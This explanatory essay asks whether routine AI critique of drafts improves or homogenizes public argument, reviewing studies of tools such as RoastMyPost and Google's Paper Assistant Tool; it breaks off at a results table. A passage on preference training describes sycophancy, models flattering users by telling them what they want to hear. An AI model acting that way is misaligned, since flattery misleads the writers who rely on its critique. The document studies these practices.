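# Routine AI critique and the quality and diversity of public argument

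## What AI critique before publication is

AI critique before publication means asking a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comment on a draft, ask questions about it or raise objections before it is published. The writer then decides whether to revise. People do this with opinion columns, newsletters, blog posts, policy papers and scientific articles. Friends, colleagues and editors have long done the same job, but a model can comment on any draft within minutes at almost no cost, and a great many writers use the same few models. If the practice becomes routine, it could change both how good public arguments are and how much they differ from one another.

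Counts of how many writers do this are rough. In a survey of about 2,000 publishers on the newsletter platform Substack, published as *The Substack AI Report*, 45.4% said they used AI, mainly for research, ideas and help with writing rather than for generating posts. That figure does not separate critique from the other uses. In computer science, the practice has official backing. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's tool commented on more than 4,700 conference submissions before the final deadline.

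### A draft, four comments and a revision

Suppose a town resident writes a 500-word piece about bus fares for the local paper. Her main argument, the overall claim the text defends, is that the town should abolish fares. She gives three supporting reasons: more people would ride, car traffic would fall, and the town spends nearly as much on collecting fares as it takes in. She pastes the draft into an AI chatbot and asks for the strongest objections.

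The AI makes four comments. The figure on collection costs has no source. The new riders may be people who now walk or cycle, in which case traffic would not fall. The piece does not explain how the town would replace the lost revenue. And the opening line, which calls the council cowardly, may put off undecided readers.

She looks up the town's budget, finds that collection costs only a fifth of fare income, and cuts that reason. She has no evidence about traffic either, so she now claims only that free buses would help people without cars. She adds a paragraph proposing higher parking charges to answer the point about revenue. She keeps the opening line because she means it. The published piece has the same main argument as the draft and the same stance, meaning the side it takes and how firmly. Its supporting reasons have changed a good deal, and although she wrote every word, she included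 the parking charges only because of a model's comment about revenue.

### Neighbouring practices

AI critique differs from AI rewriting because the writer still writes the words herself. In rewriting, a model produces or alters the text by editing, continuing or drafting it, which leaves traces that software can look for. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported that a detector called Pangram labelled 10 of 310 recent guest pieces in three leading American newspapers as at least 80% AI. Because the detector works from the wording, it can't show how many writers of the other 300 pieces asked a model for objections before publishing.

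Autocomplete suggests the next few words while the writer is still composing, so there is no finished passage for it to critique. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), which reviews several kinds of writing aid, notes that predictive suggestions can still steer writers toward the language a system offers.

Automated moderation happens after a writer submits a text. LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector for AI-written text. The writer learns that the post was rejected but gets no help with its argument.

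AI peer review can look much more like critique, because it may contain the same comments. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish four roles for AI in scientific review: a tool for authors, a tool for human reviewers, a supporting reviewer that produces its own full report, and complete automation of the process. Only the tool for authors is AI critique. An author can ignore a mistaken objection from her own tool, but if the same objection reaches the people or programs that decide on acceptance, she has to answer it or risk rejection.

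### Hard cases

Many comments include a replacement sentence. A model might tell the bus writer that her claim about traffic is too strong and offer a softer version. If she rewords the sentence herself, the model has only given critique. If she pastes in the model's version, that sentence is AI rewriting, though the rest of the piece is still hers. Writing software makes the difference easy to miss. In the LessWrong editor, an AI agent with permission only to comment can still leave suggested edits, which the writer accepts or rejects one at a time. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a similar risk in chat windows, where writers given feedback on a whole document lose the cues they need to evaluate it and may just copy and paste.

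Another writer reads the comments, approves of them, pastes them back and asks the model to apply them. Her request turns critique into AI rewriting. She has agreed that the objections deserve answers but has not chosen the answers, and the model might replace the bus revenue with a sales tax that she would never support. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) tested this step by having a model revise essay drafts using comments from human experts. The model made different writers' essays more alike (homogenization), but the experts' comments lessened this effect. In AI critique, however, the model comments and the writer revises, so the finding may not apply.

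The size of a change also doesn't determine whether the AI is critiquing or rewriting. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades changes to a text's form from F0 (none) through spelling, grammar and local style to F4, which rearranges the ideas. A model that silently corrects commas is rewriting, though the change is at the low end of this scale and doesn't affect the argument. A comment advising the writer to open with her second reason is only critique, even if she takes the advice and makes an F4 change.

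Communities that set rules for AI use disagree more about borrowed ideas than about borrowed words. LessWrong lets writers use facts, arguments and examples that they developed with a model's help, as long as the language is their own. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, recommends asking a model for feedback on a draft and then editing the draft in response. It automatically labels only posts whose wording appears to come from a model. Wikipedia's editors are stricter, and allow a model to suggest refinements to an editor's own writing "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own" (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). A comment that proposed the parking charges outright would satisfy both forums but break Wikipedia's rule. One commenter on the EA Forum policy pointed out that a person can adopt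 a model's faulty reasoning and write it up entirely in their own words.

### Choices that shape the practice

AI critics differ most in the form of their comments. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a critic for student essays that plays devil's advocate and only asks questions. The system in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) also starts with questions, but once students have explained what they want to change, it marks the planned revisions in their text. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) uses the term "non-directive" for comments that encourage reflection without prescribing an exact fix. More directive critics may suggest a particular remedy or even supply the new wording, which is close to rewriting. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) makes the case for feedback in fiction on the grounds that it leaves the writer more agency over the edits. Asking questions may also help preserve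 diversity, because writers can answer the same question differently rather than all being given the same remedy.

AI critique can be optional or expected, and its comments can be private or visible to others. When the machine learning conference ICLR offered authors Google's tool for its 2027 edition, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues promised in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that use was voluntary and that reviewers would never see the feedback. Under those terms, an author can ignore a bad comment without consequence. If readers or employers can see the comments, a writer has a reason to follow them even when she thinks they are wrong.

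Finally, a writer may consult one critic or several. Several critics need not mean several models, as the best-documented tool for public writing shows.

### RoastMyPost

*Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a free, experimental tool aimed mainly at people who write for the two forums above. A writer submits a draft, chooses from a list of checks and gets comments on particular passages within about five minutes. The fact check looks up claims through a search service and then assesses them. The fallacy check uses a list of error types. The math check uses ordinary calculation software and falls back on a model's judgement, and the link check confirms that a linked site exists but not that it is relevant. Other checks cover spelling and numerical forecasts. A broader check reviews the whole post and returns at most five comments and a numerical rating. At launch, almost all of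 the model calls went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a writer who ran every check got feedback mostly from one model.

Most of the checks split a post into chunks and examine each separately, which is fast and cheap. One early user reported that the tool found two real errors in a technical post: a statement that the layers of a language model operate in parallel (only the operations within a layer do) and a superfluous "the". It also repeatedly flagged what it called wild leaps of logic in the introduction, presumably because the check never received the second half of the post, which contained the justifications.

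Others had the same problem. Aidan Kankyoku, replying to Gooen, said that one flag was on an opening claim that most of the post went on to support, and another was on a view that the post quoted in order to criticise. Almost none of the flags Kankyoku saw called for an edit. Anthony DiGiovanni, who tried two of the reviewers on philosophical drafts, found them far too hostile to hedging but somewhat useful for showing how readers might misunderstand a passage. Gooen conceded that the fallacy check was too aggressive and recommended using the tool to raise issues that a person then checks. Newer models should misread fewer passages, but a check that receives only a fragment will still lack the rest of the argument.

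Gooen also imagined uses that would make this private, optional practice public and expected. A blogger could link to the tool's evaluation to show readers that a post is reliable, and the head of a small research organisation could make the tool part of quality control before publication. Gooen thought the tool was too unreliable for either use at the time.

### Concepts behind the evidence

Splitting a post into chunks is a design decision in one tool, but other tendencies of a critic come from *preference training*. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then collect pairs of answers to the same request and have people choose the answer they prefer. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second model to score answers, on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. Under this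 assumption, people prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This strengthens whatever the judges liked, including flattery if they liked it. That is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In a *randomized experiment*, researchers test whether a practice causes an effect by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and then comparing the outcomes. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 354 economics students received either handwritten comments from teaching assistants or comments that the assistants had prepared with AI suggestions available. The students in the AI group produced better revisions, and because they were assigned to it by chance, the AI suggestions are the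 likely cause. The gains were also larger where assistants adopted more of the suggestions, but this is weaker evidence of an effect, because the assistants chose how many to adopt, and those who adopted many may have differed in other ways.

*Embedding similarity* is a score of how close two texts are in meaning. A model trained to place texts with related meanings near each other converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, pictured as arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers can average the score over all 1,225 pairs in a set of 50 essays, then compare the averages for essays written with and without AI. The score is a crude measure of whether two texts make similar arguments. An essay for free buses and an essay against them may score as very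 similar because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

### Two arguments about the result

The case that AI critique improves public argument runs as follows.

1. The critic finds flaws that the writer missed.
2. Writers act on the comments.
3. The revised texts are better than the texts the same writers would otherwise have published.
4. Better texts make better public debate.
5. So routine AI critique improves public debate.

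The false figure about collection costs in the bus example illustrates the first two premises. The model flagged it, and the writer checked it and cut it. The third premise covers all her changes, including any sound point she dropped because of a bad comment. The fourth moves from single texts to what readers and opponents do with them.

The case that AI critique narrows public argument starts from the critics themselves.

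1. Critics share tendencies, because many writers use the same model or models with similar training.
2. The comments carry these tendencies.
3. Writers adopt them when they revise, so their texts come to differ less.
4. The differences lost were worth having.
5. So routine AI critique makes public debate poorer.

Residents of two hundred towns might all write about bus fares and use the same AI critic. If it objects to hedging, as DiGiovanni found, all two hundred pieces may lose their qualifications. If it always asks about lost revenue, the writers may all add a paragraph on funding and, with a limit of 500 words, have to cut something else. Cutting a false figure is no loss, but some writers may cut the one local reason that no other town's paper would have printed.

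## Whether AI critique makes published arguments better

The claim that AI critique makes writing better could mean that writers revise after getting it, that they are satisfied with it, that readers rate the revised text more highly, or that the revised text has fewer errors. These results often occur together, but not always. The bus fare writer added a paragraph on parking charges because of a model's comment. If she overestimated how much the charges would raise, she added an error, though she may well be pleased with the critique and readers may prefer a version that explains where the money will come from. When she cut the false figure about collection costs, she removed an error, but if that figure was her most striking reason, some readers would have preferred the first version.

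The case for AI critique depends on the published text being better than what the same writer would have published without it. Testing this requires a comparison group of writers without the critic and a measure of the finished text's quality, and few studies have both. Revision and satisfaction are the easiest outcomes to measure, because websites can log edits and surveys can collect opinions.

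### Do writers revise?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on AI critique, measured revision in 31,020 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. The team split the papers at random. For 15,542 of them, it emailed the authors a link to a private page with an AI review of the paper, some alternative titles and a grammar check. It sent nothing for the other 15,478. The emails went out one to five months after the papers were first posted, and the team excluded any paper that already had a second version by then.

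Over the following month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions and papers in the control group 0.039. The difference is a 12.55% increase, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The feedback group included authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. These authors had also already made their papers public and had not asked for comments. A columnist who asks a model for objections before publishing is much more likely to act on them.

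The effect showed up mainly among less established authors. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language, by 18.9% for authors early in their careers, and by 20.2% for authors with a low h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. The estimates for more established authors were small and compatible with no effect. This pattern is what one would expect if a model's comments matter most to people with few colleagues to ask, but finding a clear effect in one group and an uncertain one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

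One weakness is that the control group received no email. Any email about a paper might remind its author to update it, even if only to fix a typo she had known about for months. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought people would take it for spam. They argue that the content of the email mattered, partly because the feedback group leaned toward substantive changes over surface edits, though this difference was only suggestive. They also found that, among authors with little sign of earlier AI use, those who received feedback had slightly more AI-like text in their abstracts over the next year (an estimated 15.0%, against 14.2%). But a reminder that AI tools exist could have had the same effect. The experiment did not measure whether the revised papers were better than the originals.

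People revise far more often when the comments arrive while they are still working. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this with peer reviewers, instead of authors, at the ICLR 2025 conference. A peer review is a short argument about a paper's merits, so this was a trial of AI critique, although all the users were specialists. The team randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, an AI system could post private comments on it, which the reviewer was free to ignore. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

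Those two percentages cover slightly different kinds of reviews. The system skipped 2,692 of the selected reviews because they were already well written, and withheld comments on another 829 because the comments failed automatic checks. The 26.6% therefore excludes many of the best reviews, which the 9.4% includes. But even if nobody revised any of the reviews that got no comments, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the comments clearly caused a good deal of revising.

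### Are writers satisfied?

Some of those reviewers revised their reviews without rating the advice highly. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had used the same system at ICLR 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the feedback was 4.24 for usefulness, which is statistically indistinguishable from the neutral midpoint of 4, and 3.88 for constructiveness. Yet 56.9% said they had revised their reviews. One reviewer who had not revised complained that the suggestions only concerned how the review was expressed.

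The 56.9% figure is more than twice the rate in the full trial, presumably because people who answer a survey about a tool are more engaged with it than most users. The same problem affects the best-known figures in favour of AI critique, which come from Google's Paper Assistant Tool for authors. Google first offered it at STOC 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference, and then at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference.

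Authors who answered the surveys were enthusiastic. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the papers submitted to STOC by the end of the experiment had opted in. A little over 100 people answered the survey, and 97% of those who agreed to let Google publish their answers found the feedback helpful. For ICML, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, and 92.1% of respondents said they would use the tool again.

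These respondents selected themselves twice, first by choosing to use the tool and then by choosing to answer the survey. About 800 of the 869 ICML responses came from authors who would use the tool again. If each response was about a different paper, the true share would be 98% if all the other authors felt the same way and 18% if none of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't tell from the survey alone where between them the true share lies. An author has good reason to respond if the tool saved them from publishing a false theorem or angered them with bad advice, but may not bother if it gave them a page of bland comments.

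The published figures are also inconsistent. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while Jayaram and colleagues' later paper on the tool reports 90.7% of 733 respondents. Leaving out some of the responses could not have produced this gap, because the smaller group includes more people who found the feedback helpful, about 665 compared with about 637.

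Authors can find feedback helpful even when much of it is wrong. In the same surveys, only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded, meaning factual. If one comment in ten exposes a fatal mistake, an author may put up with the other nine, provided she can tell which is which. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say the STOC authors could do this because they were experts in their fields. A newsletter writer who has just read up on a subject is less able to do this, and might be equally satisfied with comments she should have rejected.

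Organisers of other conferences were persuaded to offer the tool. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues announced a version for NeurIPS 2026 with better literature search and an analysis of each paper's strengths and weaknesses. They warned that it might still flag correct statements or miss real flaws. They also advised authors who disagreed with a suggestion to consider adding a justification to the paper, in case a human reviewer raised the same point. This is sensible advice for getting a paper accepted, and it shows why authors might value the tool even when it is wrong. ICLR offered the tool to authors in September 2026. In the announcement, Andreas and colleagues cited a NeurIPS survey in which 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance", which could refer to the papers or to the tool.

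### Do readers prefer the revised text?

The ICLR 2025 trial asked readers to judge revised texts, but the result depends on the kind of critique the system gave. The system made five calls to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automatic tests then checked, among other things, that the comments did more than repeat what the reviewer had written. If the comments failed these tests twice, the reviewer received none.

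Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to address vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They deliberately did not build it to suggest new ideas. The great majority of its comments were about vagueness, because it could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage the reviewer had overlooked. If a reviewer called an assumption too strong, for example, a typical comment asked where the assumption would fail.

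Two blinded AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team had picked these reviews from cases where the reviewer received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice. They were a minority, since nearly three quarters of those who got comments didn't revise at all. The researchers also didn't rate any reviews from the control group, so the 89% doesn't show how much the AI added beyond the improvement people usually make when they reread and revise their work unaided.

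The raters may also have responded to length. Reviewers who revised after feedback lengthened their reviews by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a review's length biased the people judging it.

Some other outcomes were measured across all the selected reviews, so self-selection isn't an issue for them. Authors wrote replies that were 6% longer (855 words on average, against 807) when the system had been free to comment on the review, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible, since a specific criticism gives an author more to respond to. But longer replies are weak evidence that the two sides came closer to the truth. The share of papers accepted was 32.3% where at least one review had been selected and 30.8% where none had, a difference that could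 easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because a better review can lead to a bad paper being rejected as well as a good one being accepted.

In one published example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, but it isn't obviously a better criticism. In another example, a reviewer complained that a method for classifying images had not been applied to other visual tasks. The system proposed two questions about how the method might be adapted, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This was AI rewriting, and the questions went beyond the original complaint, even though the designers had meant the system to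 stay within the reviewer's own ideas.

The best evidence from this trial is that an AI critic can get people to state their existing criticisms more precisely. An equivalent critic for the bus fare piece would ask which car journeys the writer expected free buses to replace, but would never mention the town's lost revenue. A chatbot asked for the strongest objections to an argument is a different kind of critic, and the trial provides little evidence on whether it helps.

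Education researchers have made more direct comparisons. In the trial with economics students, teaching assistants filtered the AI's suggestions, but *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises several randomized trials in which the feedback came from a language model. In one, AI feedback improved people's revisions by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no feedback. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI feedback did better than about 58% of those without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The gain is small but real. However, the comparison was with no feedback at all, and many people who write for the public already have a friend or an editor who reads their drafts.

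### Does the text have fewer errors?

The strongest evidence that AI critics can find serious errors comes from mathematics and computer science. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper by theme and assigns more computing power to the harder parts. A separate agent then examines each part with access to the whole paper, which should prevent the mistakes RoastMyPost made when it read passages in isolation. A final agent combines the reports and searches the web to catch papers or theorems the model has invented.

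Jayaram and colleagues tested this design on SPOT, a collection of scientific manuscripts with confirmed mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. They used only the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which contained 29 errors. The tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In a paper on Banach spaces, the response to the single request treated a false claim as true, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The papers' authors and their colleagues had missed these errors before the papers appeared, so a tool that catches nine in ten of them is very useful.

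The score counts only the known errors that the tool found, not its false alarms. Authors at the two conferences named false alarms among the tool's most common problems, as it sometimes claimed that a correct proof was wrong. They also used an earlier version of the tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the SPOT result probably overstates how well that version performed.

False alarms from AI critique can add up. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers with comments from ten simulated reviewers per paper, all using Claude Opus 4.7. The AI comments at least partly matched 85% of the human reviewers' concerns. They averaged 94 per paper before the software grouped similar ones, and 29 of those matched nothing a human had raised. With four simulated reviewers, the author had 38 comments to read, which covered 72% of the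 human concerns. Unmatched comments aren't necessarily mistaken, since human reviewers miss things too, but someone has to check them. Wu did not test whether the comments improved any drafts.

The evidence that authors fix what the critic finds comes from the surveys. At ICML, 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory said the tool had identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC the figure was 11.6%. Among ICML respondents whose papers had experiments, 31% ran new ones because of the feedback. The surveys don't measure how common such cases were among all users, but they show that the tool caught serious mistakes in real drafts. One author told Google about a bug that "evaded us for months", and had to change or add seven or eight pages to fix it.

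Papers in these fields probably have fewer errors when their authors use a good AI critic, but nobody has yet measured this by checking finished papers written with and without one. The net reduction in errors is probably smaller than the number the critic finds. Seven new pages written just before a deadline can contain mistakes of their own, and the critic regularly misses some flaws.

Readers may also find the remaining errors harder to notice. Jayaram and colleagues warn that authors who use AI to remove obvious problems may produce papers that look stronger than they are, which makes it harder for human reviewers to tell which ones are good. The same could happen with opinion writing. Readers often take an unsupported figure or a clumsy inference as a sign that the writer hasn't thought the subject through. If a critic helps the writer fix these but a more basic mistake remains, the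 piece has fewer errors, but readers may be more likely to believe that mistake.

### Political discussion

Direct evidence on public argument is much thinner than on science. None of the experiments here randomly assigned some columnists or bloggers an AI critic and then checked the accuracy of what they published. The available studies look at short messages, and most measure tone or what readers thought.

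In an early and influential experiment, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some conversations, chosen at random, one partner had an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. On every other turn, the assistant intercepted that person's message and offered three new versions. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit a message or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

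The new versions were more polite and acknowledged the other side more readily, while keeping to the same topics. People whose partner had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected, if the partner received at least one suggestion. They also became somewhat more willing to respect opponents' views in general. The writers who used the assistant did not rate the conversation any higher. Neither side changed its position on gun laws more than people in ordinary conversations did. The benefits had gone when the researchers followed up almost three months later.

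The study tested AI rewriting, so it is only indirect evidence of what AI comments might do. It also didn't test argument quality. Argyle and colleagues note that studies of political debate often rate the rigor of arguments and evidence, whereas they asked people how the conversation felt. Rewriting can make a bad argument for gun control more polite without making it better. Still, people may be more willing to consider an objection from someone who has shown they understood the other side, and that could help arguments improve over a longer exchange.

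More recent work has moved from politeness to how people reason. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that nudged people to show more intellectual humility in political posts, meaning to acknowledge the limits of what they know. The nudges worked on a range of contentious topics, including in discussions where earlier posts were arrogant, and people posted as often as before.

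A classifier running on GPT-4.1 measured humility by labelling each post as humble, neutral or arrogant. It mislabelled about 40% of humble posts and about 40% of arrogant posts as neutral. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that such errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. A bigger problem is that the intervention was also based on the classifier, so people may partly have learned to write posts that it labels as humble. A humbler post also isn't necessarily more correct, and a writer who has good evidence for a claim makes her argument worse if she hedges it to satisfy a critic.

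The experiment closest to AI critique of public argument concerns Community Notes, short notes that volunteers write to add context to misleading posts on the social network X. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write a note about a partisan post. Each writer then received, at random, GPT-4 feedback that argued against the note, supported it or only rephrased it, and had seven minutes to revise. Another 1,354 people from both parties rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate.

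Raters from both parties were more likely to judge that a note had improved when its final version was closer in meaning to the feedback. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that writers used counterarguments less readily than other kinds of feedback, but that notes were most likely to improve when writers did use them. Counterarguments had a clear advantage over supportive feedback among Republican raters, while the two were almost equal among Democratic raters.

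This is encouraging for people who ask a model to argue against their drafts, but it depends heavily on how the researchers measured uptake, which was by embedding similarity between the feedback and the revised note. A writer who received a rephrased version of her own note would score high without changing a word, while one who thought about a counterargument and answered it in her own terms might score low. Writers also chose whether to use the feedback, and those who engaged with a counterargument might have improved their notes anyway. Everyone got some kind of feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working on the note for seven more minutes. In one example that the raters liked, the writer kept the same stance but borrowed phrases from the feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from GPT-4's wording.

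An AI can also improve a discussion without working on anyone's draft. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had a bot monitor political chats and introduce arguments that nobody had made. The range of arguments widened, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. An AI critiquing a draft privately might raise the same missing argument, but other people would see it only if the writer included it.

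Some of the results from science should carry over to opinion writing. The bus fare writer's claim about collection costs was as plainly false as a faulty equation, and she could check it against the town's budget. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so current critics probably find more of these errors than those in most of the experiments did. It is much less clear how well they help with the rest of her argument, such as whether free travel for people without cars is worth higher parking charges for everyone else. The Paper Assistant Tool was built to look for objective errors and avoids subjective assessments, so its results don't show how well models assess such trade-offs. If a model criticizes her view of the trade-off as weak, she has no proof to check, and she may find it harder than the STOC authors did to know when the critic is wrong.

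## What AI critique does to the writer's own thinking

A writer can publish a better argument without getting better at arguing. The model's comments led the bus fare writer to cut a false figure, but we can't tell from that whether she would check such a figure unprompted next time. To find out, researchers have to test the writer on something new without the critic.

Revising with AI can improve an essay without improving the writer's learning. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), students who revised an essay with ChatGPT's help raised their scores significantly but were no better than other groups at applying what they had learned in a new context.

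### Why an outside critic should help

The main reason to expect critique to help is the argumentative theory of reasoning, proposed by the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber. *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that reasoning serves to persuade others and to judge their arguments. Both are useful to humans, who depend on communication and are vulnerable to misinformation. When people produce arguments, they mostly look for reasons on their own side, a tendency called myside bias, and settle for weak ones. They are more careful when they evaluate arguments aimed at them. A person writing alone therefore tends to accept weak arguments that a critic could evaluate more strictly. In a later review, Mercier argued that debate improves reasoning because people spend more of their effort evaluating arguments and less producing them.

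Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They had 237 people solve five logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside another answer and explanation, supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the reminder was false, and the "other person's" answer and explanation were really the participant's own. Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. Among them, 66% of people whose original answer was wrong rejected it, compared with 41% of those whose answer was right, so people were more discerning as well as stricter when they thought the argument was someone else's. In a second experiment, 58% rejected their own argument.

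The people who noticed the trick had tended to do better on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the others may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. If so, the experiment exaggerates how lenient careful writers are with themselves. But it avoids an objection to some earlier evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad. One reply to the 2011 paper, published alongside Weber and Johnson's *Query theory*, called that evidence circular because the researchers had defined strong arguments as the ones that people in a pretest found strong. The experiment used logic problems, where the rules of logic determine which answer is valid.

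The trick also made people believe they disagreed with the argument. Trouche and colleagues note that people evaluate an argument superficially when they like its conclusion, whoever made it. A friend who shares the bus fare writer's politics may therefore miss the same gaps she does. A model she asks for objections could do better, provided it doesn't just praise the draft.

The writer also has to judge the model's objections, and the theory predicts that she will be strict with them. This protects her from bad advice but could make her slow to take good advice, as the Community Notes writers were when GPT-4 argued against them. The fact that the objection comes from a machine may matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They call the result preliminary,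 and add that trust should still influence how much effort people put into understanding someone's reasons. A writer who expects a chatbot's comments to be generic may therefore skim them and miss an important one.

### Why it might do harm

The opposing view is that a critic who is always available replaces the writer's own search for mistakes. Writers have good reason to look for the obvious objections first when they can ask a busy editor only once, and much less reason when comments are free and arrive within minutes.

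*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* compared students who revised essays with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist. All three groups elaborated and reorganised their essays, but the ChatGPT group did relatively less evaluating of their own work than either of the others. Such evaluation is part of metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking. The human expert was also an outside critic, so outside help alone can't explain the difference.

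Experiments with other tasks have found that people do worse after AI help is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, and about half of them had an AI at first. On three final problems without it, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more of them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu varied the cost of asking for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse after it was removed. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves gained more skill. But the participants chose when to ask, so some may have asked because they were already struggling.

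In both experiments, people could get help before they had an answer of their own, but someone who asks for critique has already written a draft. The question is whether this difference in timing matters.

### Early help and late help

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the timing directly. They asked 393 Americans to imagine they were on a city council, decide whether to accept a company's offer, and explain their decision in an essay. The company had contaminated the local water and would help deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had seven documents that took different sides and varied in trustworthiness, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a union resolution.

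Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly assigned people to have access to a chatbot for the first third of the time (early), the last third (late), the whole time (continuous) or not at all. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and could answer questions about all the documents.

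Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. The myside bias score was the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer, so a lower score meant a more balanced essay. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points. A model graded the essays, and its grades agreed well with one researcher's manual scores for 100 participants.

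| Time and chatbot access | Essay score | Valid arguments | Myside bias | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, early | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 1.96 |
| 10 minutes, continuous | 3.49 | 3.26 | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| 10 minutes, late | 1.86 | 2.58 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| 10 minutes, none | 2.75 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.11 |
| 30 minutes, early | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| 30 minutes, continuous | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
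| 30 minutes, late | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| 30 minutes, none | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

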